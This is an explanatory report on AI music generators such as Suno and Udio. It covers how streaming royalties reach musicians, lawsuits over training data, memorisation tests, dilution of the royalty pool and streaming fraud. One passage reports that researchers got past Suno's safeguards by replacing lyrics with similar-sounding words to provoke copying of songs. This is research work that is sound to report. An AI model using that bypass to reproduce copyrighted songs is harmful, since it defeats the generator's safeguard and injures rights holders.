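# AI music platforms and working musicians: copyright, the musical commons and compensation

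## How recorded music pays musicians, and what AI music generators change

An AI music generator produces new audio, often a complete song with singing, lyrics and instruments, from a text or audio prompt. Its developers train it on a large number of existing recordings. Suno and Udio are the two best-known examples. Since they appeared, musicians, record companies and AI firms have argued over who should receive the money from generated music, and whether the people who made the training recordings should get a share.

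Much of the argument concerns working musicians, who earn all or part of their living by performing, recording or writing music, usually without a star's income. How much they stand to lose depends on how they get paid. The recording business pays through copyrights and contracts, which now also determine who can sue an AI firm and who receives money from a settlement.

### Two copyrights in one song

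A recorded song has two copyrights, one for the composition, meaning the written music and any lyrics, and one for the sound recording, which is one recorded performance of that composition. When a wedding band records a cover of a famous song, it makes a new sound recording, but the composition still belongs to the original writer or the writer's publisher. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright* says that different people commonly own the two copyrights and license them separately. A streaming service needs permission for both.

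The two copyrights give their owners different rights. In the United States, the owner of a sound recording can charge for public performance only when the performance is a digital audio transmission, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid*. An AM or FM station that plays a record therefore pays for the composition but owes the performers nothing. The copyright in a sound recording also covers only that particular recording. According to *Sound Recordings*, a University of Oregon textbook chapter, the same musicians could return to the same studio with the same microphones and make a perfect imitation of their earlier record without infringing the copyright in the earlier recording. This limit matters for AI music generators because their output can resemble a recording without containing any of it.

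A rights holder is whoever owns or controls one of these copyrights. Often it is a company and not a musician.

### Who does what

A songwriter usually assigns some or all of the copyright in a composition to a music publisher, which licenses the song, collects the money and keeps a portion. Publishers and songwriters also rely on collecting societies, which license music on behalf of many rights holders and distribute the fees. Examples are GEMA in Germany, STIM in Sweden, and ASCAP and BMI in the United States.

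On the recording side, the featured artist is the performer whose name is on the release. US law classes session musicians and backing singers as "non-featured" performers. In the Copyright Office's example, the song "Juice", Lizzo is the featured artist, Theron Thomas a non-featured vocalist and Ricky Reed a non-featured musician. A record label promotes and licenses the recording and pays the featured artist a royalty. Artists without a label can use a distributor, a company that delivers their tracks to streaming services for a fee or a percentage. A singer who writes her own songs and releases them through a distributor can be songwriter, featured artist and rights holder at once.

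### Where one subscription fee goes

Suppose a subscriber pays a streaming service £10 a month, ignoring tax and card charges. Most services combine that £10 with the rest of their revenue rather than paying it to the musicians the subscriber played. They set aside part of the total for rights holders (the royalty pool) and divide the pool according to each recording's share of all streams. Any one musician's share of the £10 is paid as a tiny part of a very large sum, but the proportions are easier to follow on a small one.

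Spotify pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue, about four-fifths of that for recordings and one-fifth for compositions. Relix's *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report* (2026) cites a similar estimate from the consultancy MIDiA Research: 30% stays with the service, 56% goes to the recording side and 14% goes to the publishing side. Songwriters receive 68% of the publishing share. These are averages, and *The Economics Of Music Streaming* (2023), from the musicians' groups in the Council of Music Makers, states that "every deal is different and every deal is secret."

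Under the MIDiA split, £5.60 of the £10 goes to the recording and £1.40 to the composition. How much of this a musician receives depends on the contract.

| Musician | Terms | Share of the £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed artist, average new major-label contract | 23.3% of recording money | About £1.30, after the label recovers any advance |
| Artist with an equal-split label deal | 50% of recording money | About £2.80 |
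| Independent artist with a distributor | All recording money, less fees | Close to £5.60 |
| Songwriters of the track, together | 68% of publishing money | About £0.95 |
| Session musician | One-off fee for the session | Nothing, in most countries |

The signed artist's rate comes from the UK government's *Music and streaming market study final report* (2022), for which the competition regulator examined the contracts of the three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner. Their average royalty for new artists rose from 19.7% in 2012 to 23.3% in 2021. More recent figures in Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates 2025 roundup* (2025) are consistent with this, with labels keeping 42% of streaming revenue and performers 13%.

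Even the £1.30 may not arrive. Labels commonly pay an artist an advance and then withhold royalties until they have earned it back. Artists on old contracts do worse still. AEPO-ARTIS (2022), which represents performers' collecting societies in Europe, put the average royalty on such deals at about 12.5%, and estimated that after the usual deductions the featured artist probably receives less than 5% of the money allocated to a track. In Britain the major labels have begun to disregard some of these old debts for eligible artists, according to BPI's *Targeted support now available for UK catalogue artists, songwriters and session musicians*. (The BPI is the British record labels' trade body.)

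Independent artists keep a far larger share. ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* describes self-distributed artists who pay a small fee to an upload service such as DistroKid or TuneCore and keep the vast majority of the royalties. If they write their own songs, they also keep most of the £1.40. But they have no label to pay for promotion, and a large share is worth little without many streams. The UK government study estimated that twelve million streams a year could earn an artist around £12,000, and that fewer than 1% of artists reach that number. Since April 2024, Spotify has paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months.

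Spotify reports that more than 13,800 artists "generated" at least $100,000 on the service in 2025. That money goes to rights holders. If all of it were recording royalties, an artist on the average new major-label contract would be due about $23,300 of the $100,000, before the label deducted any unrecovered advance.

Session musicians receive a fixed fee on the day and, in most countries, no share of on-demand streaming revenue, however many people listen to the record. In the UK, the minimum fee for a pop session rose from £130 to £182 in January 2026, and for an orchestral session from £92.96 to £106.90, as Rolling Stone UK reported. The Musicians' Union, which negotiated the increases, told Music Week in *'A sustainable music ecosystem that truly supports creators'* that they do not make up for the lack of royalties. Players from more than 20 British orchestras had already asked the government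 for a streaming royalty in an open letter, covered in Gramophone's *UK orchestral musicians unite to demand streaming royalties reform* (2025).

American law has a different arrangement for webcasters and satellite radio services that do not let listeners choose the track. They can use a compulsory licence, which fixes the split of royalties at 50% to the copyright owner, 45% to the featured artist, 2.5% to non-featured musicians and 2.5% to non-featured vocalists. The licence does not cover on-demand streaming.

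Many working musicians own no copyright in the music they play on. A session musician typically gets only a fee. A signed artist may have permanently given the recording to the label, as artists did in 66% of the major labels' new UK contracts in 2012 and 26.4% by 2021. When an AI firm pays to use a catalogue, it pays the rights holder, and any payment to other musicians depends on their contracts, which probably predate AI music generators. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner over this issue in June 2026.

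### Suno and Udio

Suno launched at the end of 2023 and Udio followed a few months later. On both, a user types a description of a song and the system returns finished audio. Verso Books' *Labor not property* reports that Suno had more than 10 million users early on and that Udio produced about ten music files a second, or 6 million a week. By February 2026 Suno had more than two million paying subscribers, according to its chief executive, Mikey Shulman. Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* describes users ranging from hobbyists to Grammy-winning producers.

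Both firms trained their systems on recorded music without licences from the companies that controlled it, and in June 2024 the three major labels sued. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admitted building its models from millions of sound recordings. Its defence is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, which judges apply case by case. PayAuthors also reports that on October 30, 2026, before the court had ruled on that defence, Suno asked it to pause the second suit until it ruled on fair use in the first.

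Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the next month. By September 2026 Suno was training on licensed Warner music, as Boisvert (2026) reported in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*. But Sony and Universal argued in a new lawsuit that Suno had found a roundabout way to train its latest models, version 6, on unlicensed recordings, according to Campbell (2026) in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*.

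### Three kinds of value transfer

A value transfer is a shift in who receives the money that music brings in, here from musicians to the owners of AI music generators. It can happen through unpaid training, displacement, or the new revenue that generators earn. People often conflate the three, although we can learn little about one from evidence for another.

Unpaid training means a developer copies recordings to build its system without paying for them. Rights holders lose the fee they could have charged. To establish that loss, they need to know which recordings the developer used, whether it had a licence, and what a licence would have cost. AI firms rarely publish lists of their training data, so musicians have turned to court filings and to search tools such as AI Watchdog, a project of the journalist Alex Reisner at *The Atlantic*, which has helped artists including SZA find their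 work in training datasets.

Displacement means that generated music replaces paid human work. A café chain might generate its background music instead of licensing it, or an advertiser might generate a track instead of hiring a composer. Measuring displacement requires data on bookings, fees and streams, and an estimate of what musicians would have earned without the generators. That is hard to estimate because competition for streaming income was growing well before anyone could generate a song. By the UK government's count, the number of artists releasing music rose from 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020. A fall in a musician's royalties since 2023 therefore does not by itself show that AI caused it.

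New revenue is the money people pay to generate music, mostly through subscriptions. The firms that own the systems keep it unless a licence requires them to share some of it. The evidence is in company accounts and in contracts with rights holders, and most of those contracts are confidential.

Any of these can occur without the others. In 2024 Suno's publicity featured a user who made funny songs for his wife. Nobody lost a commission to those songs, but the musicians on the training recordings may still have had a claim to payment. A generator trained only on licensed recordings could put a jingle writer out of work as easily as one trained on unlicensed recordings. And a firm could license every recording it used, sell subscriptions only to hobbyists who would never have hired a musician, and still make a large profit. Whether musicians should share in that profit beyond the licence fee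 is a question of fairness, which data on lost work would not settle.

Musicians can also lose much more than AI firms earn. If an advertiser who used to pay a composer £500 for a jingle now makes one with a £10 subscription, the composer loses £500, the AI firm gains £10, and the advertiser keeps the other £490. Adding musicians' losses to AI firms' revenue would count the £10 twice.

Unpaid training and displacement also harm different people. A label can sue over unpaid training because it owns the recordings, but the session guitarist who played on them usually owns no copyright and so cannot sue. When AI-generated music replaces a session, the guitarist loses the fee, which for most session musicians is all the recording would ever have paid.

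### The debate in outline

Musicians' organisations demand consent, compensation and transparency. They want AI firms to ask creators before using their work, share the resulting value with them, and disclose how they license and earn from it. Many campaigners say they do not oppose the technology, including Ron Gubitz, who runs the Music Artists Coalition and told Planet Money, "We're not anti-AI." The AI firms reply that their systems learn how music works and do not copy songs. Shulman (2024), in *The Future of Music*, compared Suno to a child who listens to rock obsessively and then writes new rock songs. He wrote that it picks up the "grammar" of music and that "learning is not infringing." If the courts accept that argument, the copyright claim over training fails, but a composer who has lost work to a generator is no better off. The music theorist Eric Drott raises a difficulty that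 neither side fully addresses: much of what these systems extract is the shared knowledge of musical communities, which no individual owns, so it is unclear what the firms owe for it, and to whom.

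## What AI music generators take from existing recordings

Shulman's claim that Suno picks up the "grammar" of music is partly about engineering, and researchers can test parts of it. A system could store only general patterns or also passages that it can play back, depending on how developers build it and which recordings they use.

### From a recording to a generator

Suno and Udio keep their designs secret, so the clearest example is MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023. Its developers first collected about 20,000 hours of licensed music, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026).

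Developers then pair each recording with a text description, which the system needs to connect words such as "sad piano ballad" with a sound. Human-written descriptions are scarce, so many developers use a language model to write them. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, a statement about training data that California law requires, lists descriptive data from language models among the company's sources.

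Developers then compress the audio. A digital recording is a long list of numbers, 32,000 for each second in MusicGen's case. A separate neural network called a codec splits each second into 50 frames and represents each frame with four tokens. A token is the number of an entry in a table of 2,048 learned sound patterns. The first token gives the closest rough match, and each of the others corrects some of the remaining error, much as one might approximate 7.38 by taking 7, adding 0.4 and subtracting 0.02. A second of music becomes 200 tokens and a three-minute song becomes 36,000, which take up less than a two-hundredth of the space of the same audio at the usual 16 bits per number. The codec can also turn the tokens back into a close likeness of the recording, so a song in token form is still a copy of the song. Other systems use latent vectors, which are short lists of continuous numbers,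 instead of tokens.

Training comes next. The model receives the description and the tokens so far, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce this penalty, added up over every token in every song:

−log p(actual next token | earlier tokens, description)

The penalty is 4.6 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1%, and 0.7 if it gave it 50%. MusicGen's 20,000 hours contain about 14 billion tokens. For systems that use latent vectors, developers usually add random noise to the compressed recordings instead and train the model to remove it.

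To generate a song, the system uses the customer's prompt as the description. It draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the song is complete. The codec then turns the tokens into sound. Because the draws are random, the same prompt produces a different song each time, and Suno's website returns two per prompt. At this stage the system needs only its parameters and does not use the training recordings.

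Many developers add a further round of training that steers the model towards outputs listeners prefer. Modrzejewski and colleagues compared 25 song generators from 2025 and 2026, 11 of which had this training. Suno's disclosure also lists its customers' content and their activity on the service as training data. The labels' second lawsuit alleges that Suno developed version 6 partly from the outputs of its earlier models and from customers' preferences among them. If so, the new model could retain much of what the old ones gained from unlicensed recordings, even if Suno never used those recordings again. No court had ruled on the allegation by late October 2026.

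### Where Suno's recordings came from

In its first answer to the labels' lawsuit, Suno (2024) said it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, including "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, and had respected paywalls and passwords. In its answer to the amended complaint, Suno (2026) admitted that it had taken audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free program for downloading online video and sound. It had already told the labels in May 2025 that it used YT-DLP and a similar tool, YT-DL, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. The labels allege that these tools bypassed YouTube's encryption, a legal claim separate from the one over training.

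A hacker broke into Suno and gave reporters source code from 2023 and 2024. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* reports how many hours of audio the code listed for each source.

| Dataset in the leaked code | Hours of audio |
|---|---|
| YouTube Music (two sets) | 266,041 |
| Pond5, a stock music library | 62,117 |
| International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 |
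| Genius, a lyrics site | 17,615 |
| Deezer, a streaming service | 12,287 |
| Jamendo, a licensing platform | 3,726 |
| Freesound and MuseScore | 513 |
| Total | 381,813 |

The recordings in the table total about 44 years of sound. One file gives a count of 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. If that count is for the smaller of the two YouTube sets, the average clip lasted 3.4 minutes, about the length of a pop song. At that length, the whole table would come to fewer than seven million songs. Suno admits to tens of millions, so the leaked files probably cover only part of its collection.

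Suno replied that the breach mainly involved code it no longer uses. Other parts of the code searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to isolate the singing, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*. Deezer and Pond5 charge for access, which seems inconsistent with Suno's statement about paywalls, although 404 Media could not tell how Suno obtained material from sites other than YouTube. Jamendo has sued Suno for at least €17.8 million, alleging that it trained on a dataset of about 55,600 tracks available only for non-commercial academic use.

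The labels have also searched the training data themselves, using Audible Magic, a fingerprinting service that reduces a recording to a compact code and looks for matches. Their lawsuit originally covered 560 recordings, and fingerprinting identified 61,026 more. In August 2026 the judge refused to add these to the case because it would cause delay, and the labels filed their second suit over 60,202 recordings, as PayAuthors reports.

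Even 61,026 recordings are well under 1% of tens of millions. The labels searched only for music they control, so the figure does not show how many recordings by independent musicians Suno used. The trade blog AI Musicpreneur (2026) reports that Suno asked the court in May to keep the total number of files secret.

### Whose recordings, and with what consent

Musicians without a label have had to rely on public datasets to check whether AI developers may have used their recordings. In June 2026 The Atlantic's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* described four datasets that AI developers share with one another, all searchable through the magazine's AI Watchdog tool. The largest has 12 million tracks, another has 9 million, and the other two have more than 100,000 each. Three contain only links to YouTube or Spotify, from which developers download the audio with automated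 tools. LAION, a German non-profit that compiles data for AI research, released the largest in November 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared*.

CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* (2026) reports that the Berlin musician Hainbach found 151 of his songs in one dataset. A match shows that a song was available to developers in a convenient form, but not that Suno or Udio used it. Google and Stability AI have used tracks from one of the smaller datasets, the Free Music Archive, but nobody outside the industry knows which companies used the others.

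Studies of training data provide more evidence about disclosure than about consent. Modrzejewski and colleagues compared 105 entries for music generation systems and found that 43 described the data only as undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. Twenty named a licence or a Creative Commons collection. Neither kind of description shows whether the musicians agreed, since undisclosed data may be licensed and a company may license recordings without asking the performers. In *Towards Responsible AI Music* (2025), de Berardinis, Porcaro and colleagues argued that generative AI depends on artists' work without compensating them. None of these studies counts how many musicians gave permission, and outsiders could not count them for the undisclosed collections.

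Musicians can also consent without noticing, because the terms they accept are so broad. Google said it trained its music model Lyria 3 on material it had a right to use under its terms of service, its partner agreements and the law. CDM interprets this as including music that artists or their distributors uploaded to YouTube. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic told Planet Money that many artists are still surprised to learn that developers trained on their work.

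Modrzejewski and colleagues cite a study by Mehta and colleagues, which found that non-Western genres make up only a small fraction of the total hours in training datasets and that models perform unevenly across genres as a result. Song generators concentrate on English and Mandarin pop. Musicians in underrepresented traditions have had less of their music copied and face weaker imitations, but they would also receive little from any payment based on the contents of the training data.

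Some Black musicians make a different complaint, that their communities supplied much of the sound that makes generated music convincing. CDM quotes the singer SZA, who called Black artists "the easiest to steal from", and the producer Jaymie Silk, who listed house, soul, hip-hop, Afrobeats, footwork and R&B as sources. Neither gives figures, and the studies above classify music by genre and region, not by who made it. The argument concerns genres as well as recordings, so its strength depends on what a model retains from a genre.

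### What a trained model keeps

Suno told the court that its model stores statistical information, such as how drum beats differ between country and hip-hop or what shape a pop song tends to have, and is not a library of recordings from which it stitches samples together. The way training works supports this description for most output. Learning a pattern that occurs in ten thousand songs reduces the model's error on all of them, while learning a passage that occurs in one song reduces its error only on that song, so training favours what many songs share.

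The exceptions arise when the training data contains the same song many times, or when a prompt is so specific that only one song fits. The best prediction may then be the song itself. Researchers call this memorisation, meaning that a model has retained a training work closely enough to reproduce it.

Lyrics are especially effective at making a generator reproduce existing songs. *Bob's Confetti* by Roh and colleagues showed that YuE, an openly available song generator, can replicate songs when given their exact lyrics, as *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) recounts. Roh and colleagues also got past Suno's safeguards by replacing the lyrics with similar-sounding words. The record labels used a comparable method in their first lawsuit. They gave Suno the full lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of 1950s rock and roll, and reported that the output copied the rhythm of the chorus and the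 melodic shape of "go Johnny, go, go". Suno replied that hundreds of recordings of the song exist, so the result did not prove it had trained on the labels' version. That is a fair point about the recording, but it leaves open whether the model had memorised the composition.

How often this happens without such prompting is harder to establish. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024) reports that MusicGen's developers gave their model excerpts from training songs and found both exact and partial matches in the continuations. Two studies of Stability AI's generators found no such matches. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024) describes a test with prompts from 5,566 repeated items in the training set, where copying is most likely, and *Stable Audio Open* (2024) describes one with 11,000 random training prompts. In both, the researchers used CLAP software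 to find the outputs most similar to the training data, then listened to those.

Later work casts doubt on these clean results. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a generator that produces single instrument parts from audio prompts, which the Korean company Neutune trained on licensed music. They generated 994 parts, used four programs to search the training data for close matches, and had three listeners judge the 171 parts that at least one program flagged. The listeners confirmed 32 reproductions. CLAP had flagged only one of the 32, and a version of the test that MusicGen's developers used had flagged none, while Neutune's own software had flagged 29. A search with CLAP could therefore miss most of the copying in a model's output.

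The 32 cases still do not amount to a high rate of memorisation. In 31 of them, the training set contained a second copy of the recording used as the prompt, so the model may simply have followed the prompt. Only one output clearly reproduced a recording that the model had not been given. This happened in all eight repeat runs, but in none of eight runs after the researchers removed the accompanying music from the input.

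The best recent measurement is one in 994, but this is a minimum for one model. The three listeners, who heard only the flagged parts, were among the paper's authors, most of whom work for Neutune. The test left out vocals, bass and drums, and Kim and colleagues expect lyrics to cause more copying. None of these studies gives a rate for Suno or Udio. Together, they suggest that memorisation is uncommon in ordinary use but fairly easy to provoke for a famous song with known lyrics. In July 2026, a Munich court found that two Suno models had memorised six compositions, though the judgment is not final.

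### Why the difference matters for payment

Suppose a Suno customer asks for a Detroit techno track with melancholy synthesiser chords. Detroit techno is a style of electronic dance music that Juan Atkins, Derrick May, Kevin Saunderson and other Black musicians developed in the 1980s. The track Suno generates has a bass drum on every beat, hi-hats between the beats and short minor chords that repeat with small changes. The model gave those sounds a high probability because they recur throughout the Detroit techno recordings it was trained on. If there were 5,000 of these recordings, leaving out any one would barely have changed the new track, but if Suno had left out all of them, the model could at best have approximated the style from other dance music. The new track may not resemble any of the recordings.

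A memorised song is much easier to trace than the techno example, where there is no passage to compare and nobody owns a bass drum on every beat. Someone can compare the output with the original, hear the shared passage and look up the owner. Kim and colleagues separate two cases based on the two copyrights in a song, one in the composition and one in the sound recording. If the output matches both the tune and the sound of a recording, it points to the owners of both copyrights. If it has the same tune with different instruments, it points only to the songwriter or publisher.

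Payment for each generated track would also be tiny. Suno's $8 monthly plan allows 500 songs, or 1.6 cents per song. If Suno divided all 1.6 cents equally among the 5,000 recordings, each recording would earn one cent after 3,125 such songs. Unequal shares would require an estimate of how much each recording influenced the result, which is difficult to measure.

Imitation of a particular artist falls between these cases. A song can suggest an identifiable singer's voice and habits without copying any passage of an existing work. *Ghost in the Encoder* notes that researchers do not yet know how models come to do this.

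The owners of the 5,000 techno recordings have one claim that does not depend on what the model kept. To train on a recording, the developer first has to copy it in full, and each copy is of a particular recording with a particular owner. Charging a fee for that copying would require a list of the recordings, which Suno has not published, but no one would need to trace influence or find a memorised passage.

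## How AI-generated tracks draw on the streaming royalty pool

A Suno customer can put a generated song on Spotify or Deezer, where it earns royalties from the same pool as the recordings Suno trained on. This shrinks everyone else's share, even if the song doesn't sound like any particular artist and even if Suno had licensed all its training data. In February 2026 artists' rights groups published an open letter, "Say No To Suno", complaining that AI content "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists", according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. The complaint is correct in principle, but AI tracks take only a small amount for now, probably under 1% of royalties on the two services with usable data.

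### The dilution formula

Under pro-rata payment, a recording with s of a service's S streams receives this amount from a royalty pool R:

R × s / S

Suppose generated tracks add A streams while R stays the same. The service now divides the pool by S + A, so the recording receives R × s / (S + A). That is S / (S + A) of the old payment, and the fraction lost is:

A / (S + A)

The percentage of royalties a musician loses to generated tracks equals those tracks' share of all streams. It does not depend on how many streams the musician has, so a star and a pub singer lose the same percentage.

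Deezer can estimate both the share of streams that go to AI-generated tracks and how many of those streams are fraudulent, because it runs its own software to detect generated music. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), fully AI-generated tracks account for 1% to 3% of its streams. If Deezer paid for all of those streams, a 3% share would reduce an artist's £1,000 to £970. But Deezer found that up to 85% of them were fraudulent in 2025, and it does not pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent. At 3% and 85%, every 100 streams include 97 of other music, 2.55 fraudulent plays of generated tracks and 0.45 genuine ones. The artist's loss is then 0.45 / 97.45, or about 0.5%, which leaves about £995.

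Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, repeated both figures for Deezer in October. The figures are imprecise because the 85% is a maximum and describes 2025, while the share of streams is more recent. The table shows the loss to every other recording under different assumptions.

| Generated tracks' share of streams | No streams excluded | Half excluded as fraud | 85% excluded as fraud |
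|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

All of these percentages assume that AI music neither attracts subscribers nor drives them away, so R stays the same. At a 3% share with nothing excluded, new subscribers would have to increase R by about 3.1% to leave other musicians no worse off. That seems unlikely on Deezer, whose November 2025 survey with the polling company Ipsos found that 45% of streaming users would like to filter out fully generated music.

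The calculation also assumes that people play generated tracks on top of their usual listening. If a listener who used to fall asleep to a pianist's records switches to generated piano music instead, total streams do not change. A folk singer on the same service loses nothing, but the pianist loses the royalties from that listener's streams. Musicians as a group still lose the generated tracks' share of the pool, but the loss falls on those whose music was replaced. Musicians who record sleep, study and other background music are probably the most exposed, and their losses could be much larger than the 0.5% average.

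Services do not treat every stream alike. Royalties vary with the listener's country, and Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum excludes many tracks from the calculation. Since 2023 Deezer has given extra weight to artists with a regular audience, so the plain formula only approximates what the service pays.

### Many uploads and few listeners

AI-generated tracks made up roughly 10% of daily uploads to Deezer when the company began counting them in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Their share reached 34% that November, according to Time's *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians* (2026), and 44% by April 2026. In June it passed 50% on peak days, at nearly 90,000 tracks a day. Deezer estimated that these tracks accounted for at most 3% of streams that spring and summer.

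Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, found a similar gap on Spotify. The University of Chicago researchers started with metadata that the activist group Anna's Archive had published, which covered nearly all of Spotify's catalogue and included titles, artists and play counts. They then searched Deezer for the tracks released since January 2024 and matched 40.7 million of them, about 77%. They used Deezer's public labels to identify the AI-generated tracks, so they did not need to download any audio.

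Generated tracks rose from under 1% of weekly releases in January 2024 to more than 40% in early November 2025. But 93% of generated tracks had received fewer than 1,000 plays since release, compared with 64% of human-made tracks. Spotify does not publish exact counts below 1,000, so the researchers could not tell a track with 900 plays from one with none. Because the generated tracks were newer, the researchers also compared only plays between January and May 2026. The result was almost the same, with 92.7% of generated tracks and 67.5% of human-made tracks receiving fewer than 1,000 plays.

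Wu and colleagues applied the pro-rata rule to those five months and estimated that generated tracks earned about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties, or $13.4 million. At that rate, an artist due $1,000 would lose about $3. Deezer's figures, excluding fraudulent streams, imply a similar loss of between 0.2% and 0.5%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measurements were independent, since both rely on Deezer's detector.

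Deezer's detector is easy to fool. Wu and colleagues took 20 songs from Suno, altered each by compressing it, shifting its pitch, adding reverb or passing it through another neural network, and uploaded them to Deezer. Deezer labelled none of them as AI. The company told the researchers it had found little evidence of uploaders trying this. If many did, AI tracks' true share of streams would be higher than 3%.

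The pool pays for plays, so 90,000 tracks a day that nobody hears take nothing from it. People upload them anyway because it costs so little. The researchers estimate that annual Suno and distribution fees come to $126 for 6,000 tracks, about two cents each, and that a track with 6,000 plays a month earns around $200 a year. An uploader can therefore make a profit if only one of the 6,000 tracks reaches that level. Most tracks don't. Even among the 7% of generated tracks that earned anything, three-quarters made less than $10 in the five months, and only 1,632 tracks made more than $1,000.

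Competition from generated tracks is tougher at the modest audience sizes many working musicians hope to reach. In the most recent month of the data, about 8,500 newly released generated tracks reached 6,000 plays a month, compared with an average of about 72,000 human-made releases a month in late 2025. Generated tracks therefore made up roughly one in ten new releases at that level, far more than their 0.3% share of royalties would suggest. The researchers could not rule out that some of the plays came from bots.

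Recommendations could quickly increase the share of the royalty pool that goes to AI-generated tracks. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which holds down their share of streams. Spotify has no plans to exclude them. In the part of Spotify's recommendation network that Wu and colleagues mapped, 84% of human-made tracks never led to a generated one. They also simulated 500,000 listeners who followed the recommendations for an hour. Only 4.4% of these sessions included a generated track, but listeners who reached one had a 39% chance that the next track would also be generated.

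Some listeners already choose this music. Xania Monet, an avatar for the Mississippi poet Telisha Jones, who uses Suno to turn her words into R&B, has appeared on the Billboard charts. Other listeners may not know they are hearing it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully generated track in their playlists. One track in a large library is little evidence of listening time, but the finding shows that generated music reaches ordinary listeners on other services.

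Royalties from an AI-generated track go to whoever uploaded it, after any cut for the distributor. Suno gets none of them directly. It earns subscription fees, which for an uploader on the annual plan are about $100 a year regardless of how much the songs earn. Dilution of the royalty pool therefore mostly transfers money from musicians to uploaders, some of whom are musicians themselves. Wu and colleagues counted about 105,000 artists on Spotify who had released both human-made and generated music.

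### Streaming fraud

Fraudsters can draw on the pool without any listeners. They upload tracks, set up accounts that play them automatically, and collect the royalties. Pro-rata payment makes this profitable because an account can direct far more money to the tracks it plays than it pays in. Suppose a service pays 0.4p per stream, and a bot on a £10 plan plays 600 tracks a day. In a 30-day month it produces 18,000 streams worth £72, so the fraudster makes £62 after paying for the plan. Since about £7 of the subscription went into the pool, other rights holders lose £65.

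Michael Smith of Cornelius, North Carolina, used bots to collect streaming royalties on AI-generated songs. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* describes his case as the first US criminal prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud. He ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time, according to *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026). In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million. The US Department of Justice announced his 18-month sentence on October 6 (*North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*).

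Smith used generated music because he needed many songs. Streaming services would have noticed an enormous number of plays on one track, so he spread the plays over hundreds of thousands of tracks, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A billion fake streams of ten songs would give each song 100 million, as many as a worldwide hit. Spreading them over 200,000 songs would give each only 5,000, which attracts little attention but still exceeds Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum.

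The $8 million is tiny beside the roughly $11 billion that Spotify alone paid out in 2025, and most fraud does not involve generated music. Deezer classed 8% of all its streams in 2025 as fraudulent. Even if generated tracks made up 3% of streams that year and 85% of those were fake, they would account for only 2.55 of the 8 percentage points, less than a third. Banning generated music would not stop the rest. These figures cover only the fraud Deezer caught. Other musicians bear the full cost of the fraud it misses, because those streams still draw royalties from the pool.

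### What the streaming services do

Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) reports that Tidal pays no royalties on AI songs and that Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, bans them. AI tracks that Tidal correctly identifies therefore don't dilute its royalty pool. Deezer still pays for genuine plays of AI tracks. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete generated tracks that people had used for fraud or that had gone six months without a play. By the end of the year, it plans to add a switch that removes generated music from a user's search results.

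Spotify relies more on its 1,000-stream minimum, which excludes most generated tracks but also most human-made ones. Without the minimum, a track with 900 plays would earn about $2.50 at the rate implied by Wu and colleagues' estimates. Deleting unpopular generated tracks, as Deezer does, mainly reduces clutter and storage. It would not recover much money for musicians either, since those tracks earned little or nothing. Spotify also announced in 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks, which TechSpot describes as AI-generated.

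Labels on AI-generated tracks affect the royalty pool only if listeners act on them. YouTube labels AI-generated music and Spotify does not, according to 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In*. Apple Music has also introduced labels, but it relies on record companies and distributors to declare which of the tracks they send are AI-generated.

Stricter rules on AI-generated music make detection errors more harmful to human musicians. Deezer says its software wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks, which could mean up to nine a day if it receives about 90,000 such tracks daily. A wrongly flagged artist would lose recommendations on Deezer, while on a service that pays nothing for generated music the artist would lose royalties as well.

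### Paying by listener

User-centric payment would change how services divide the pool by directing each subscriber's contribution only to the recordings that subscriber played. SoundCloud introduced a version of this for independent artists in 2021.

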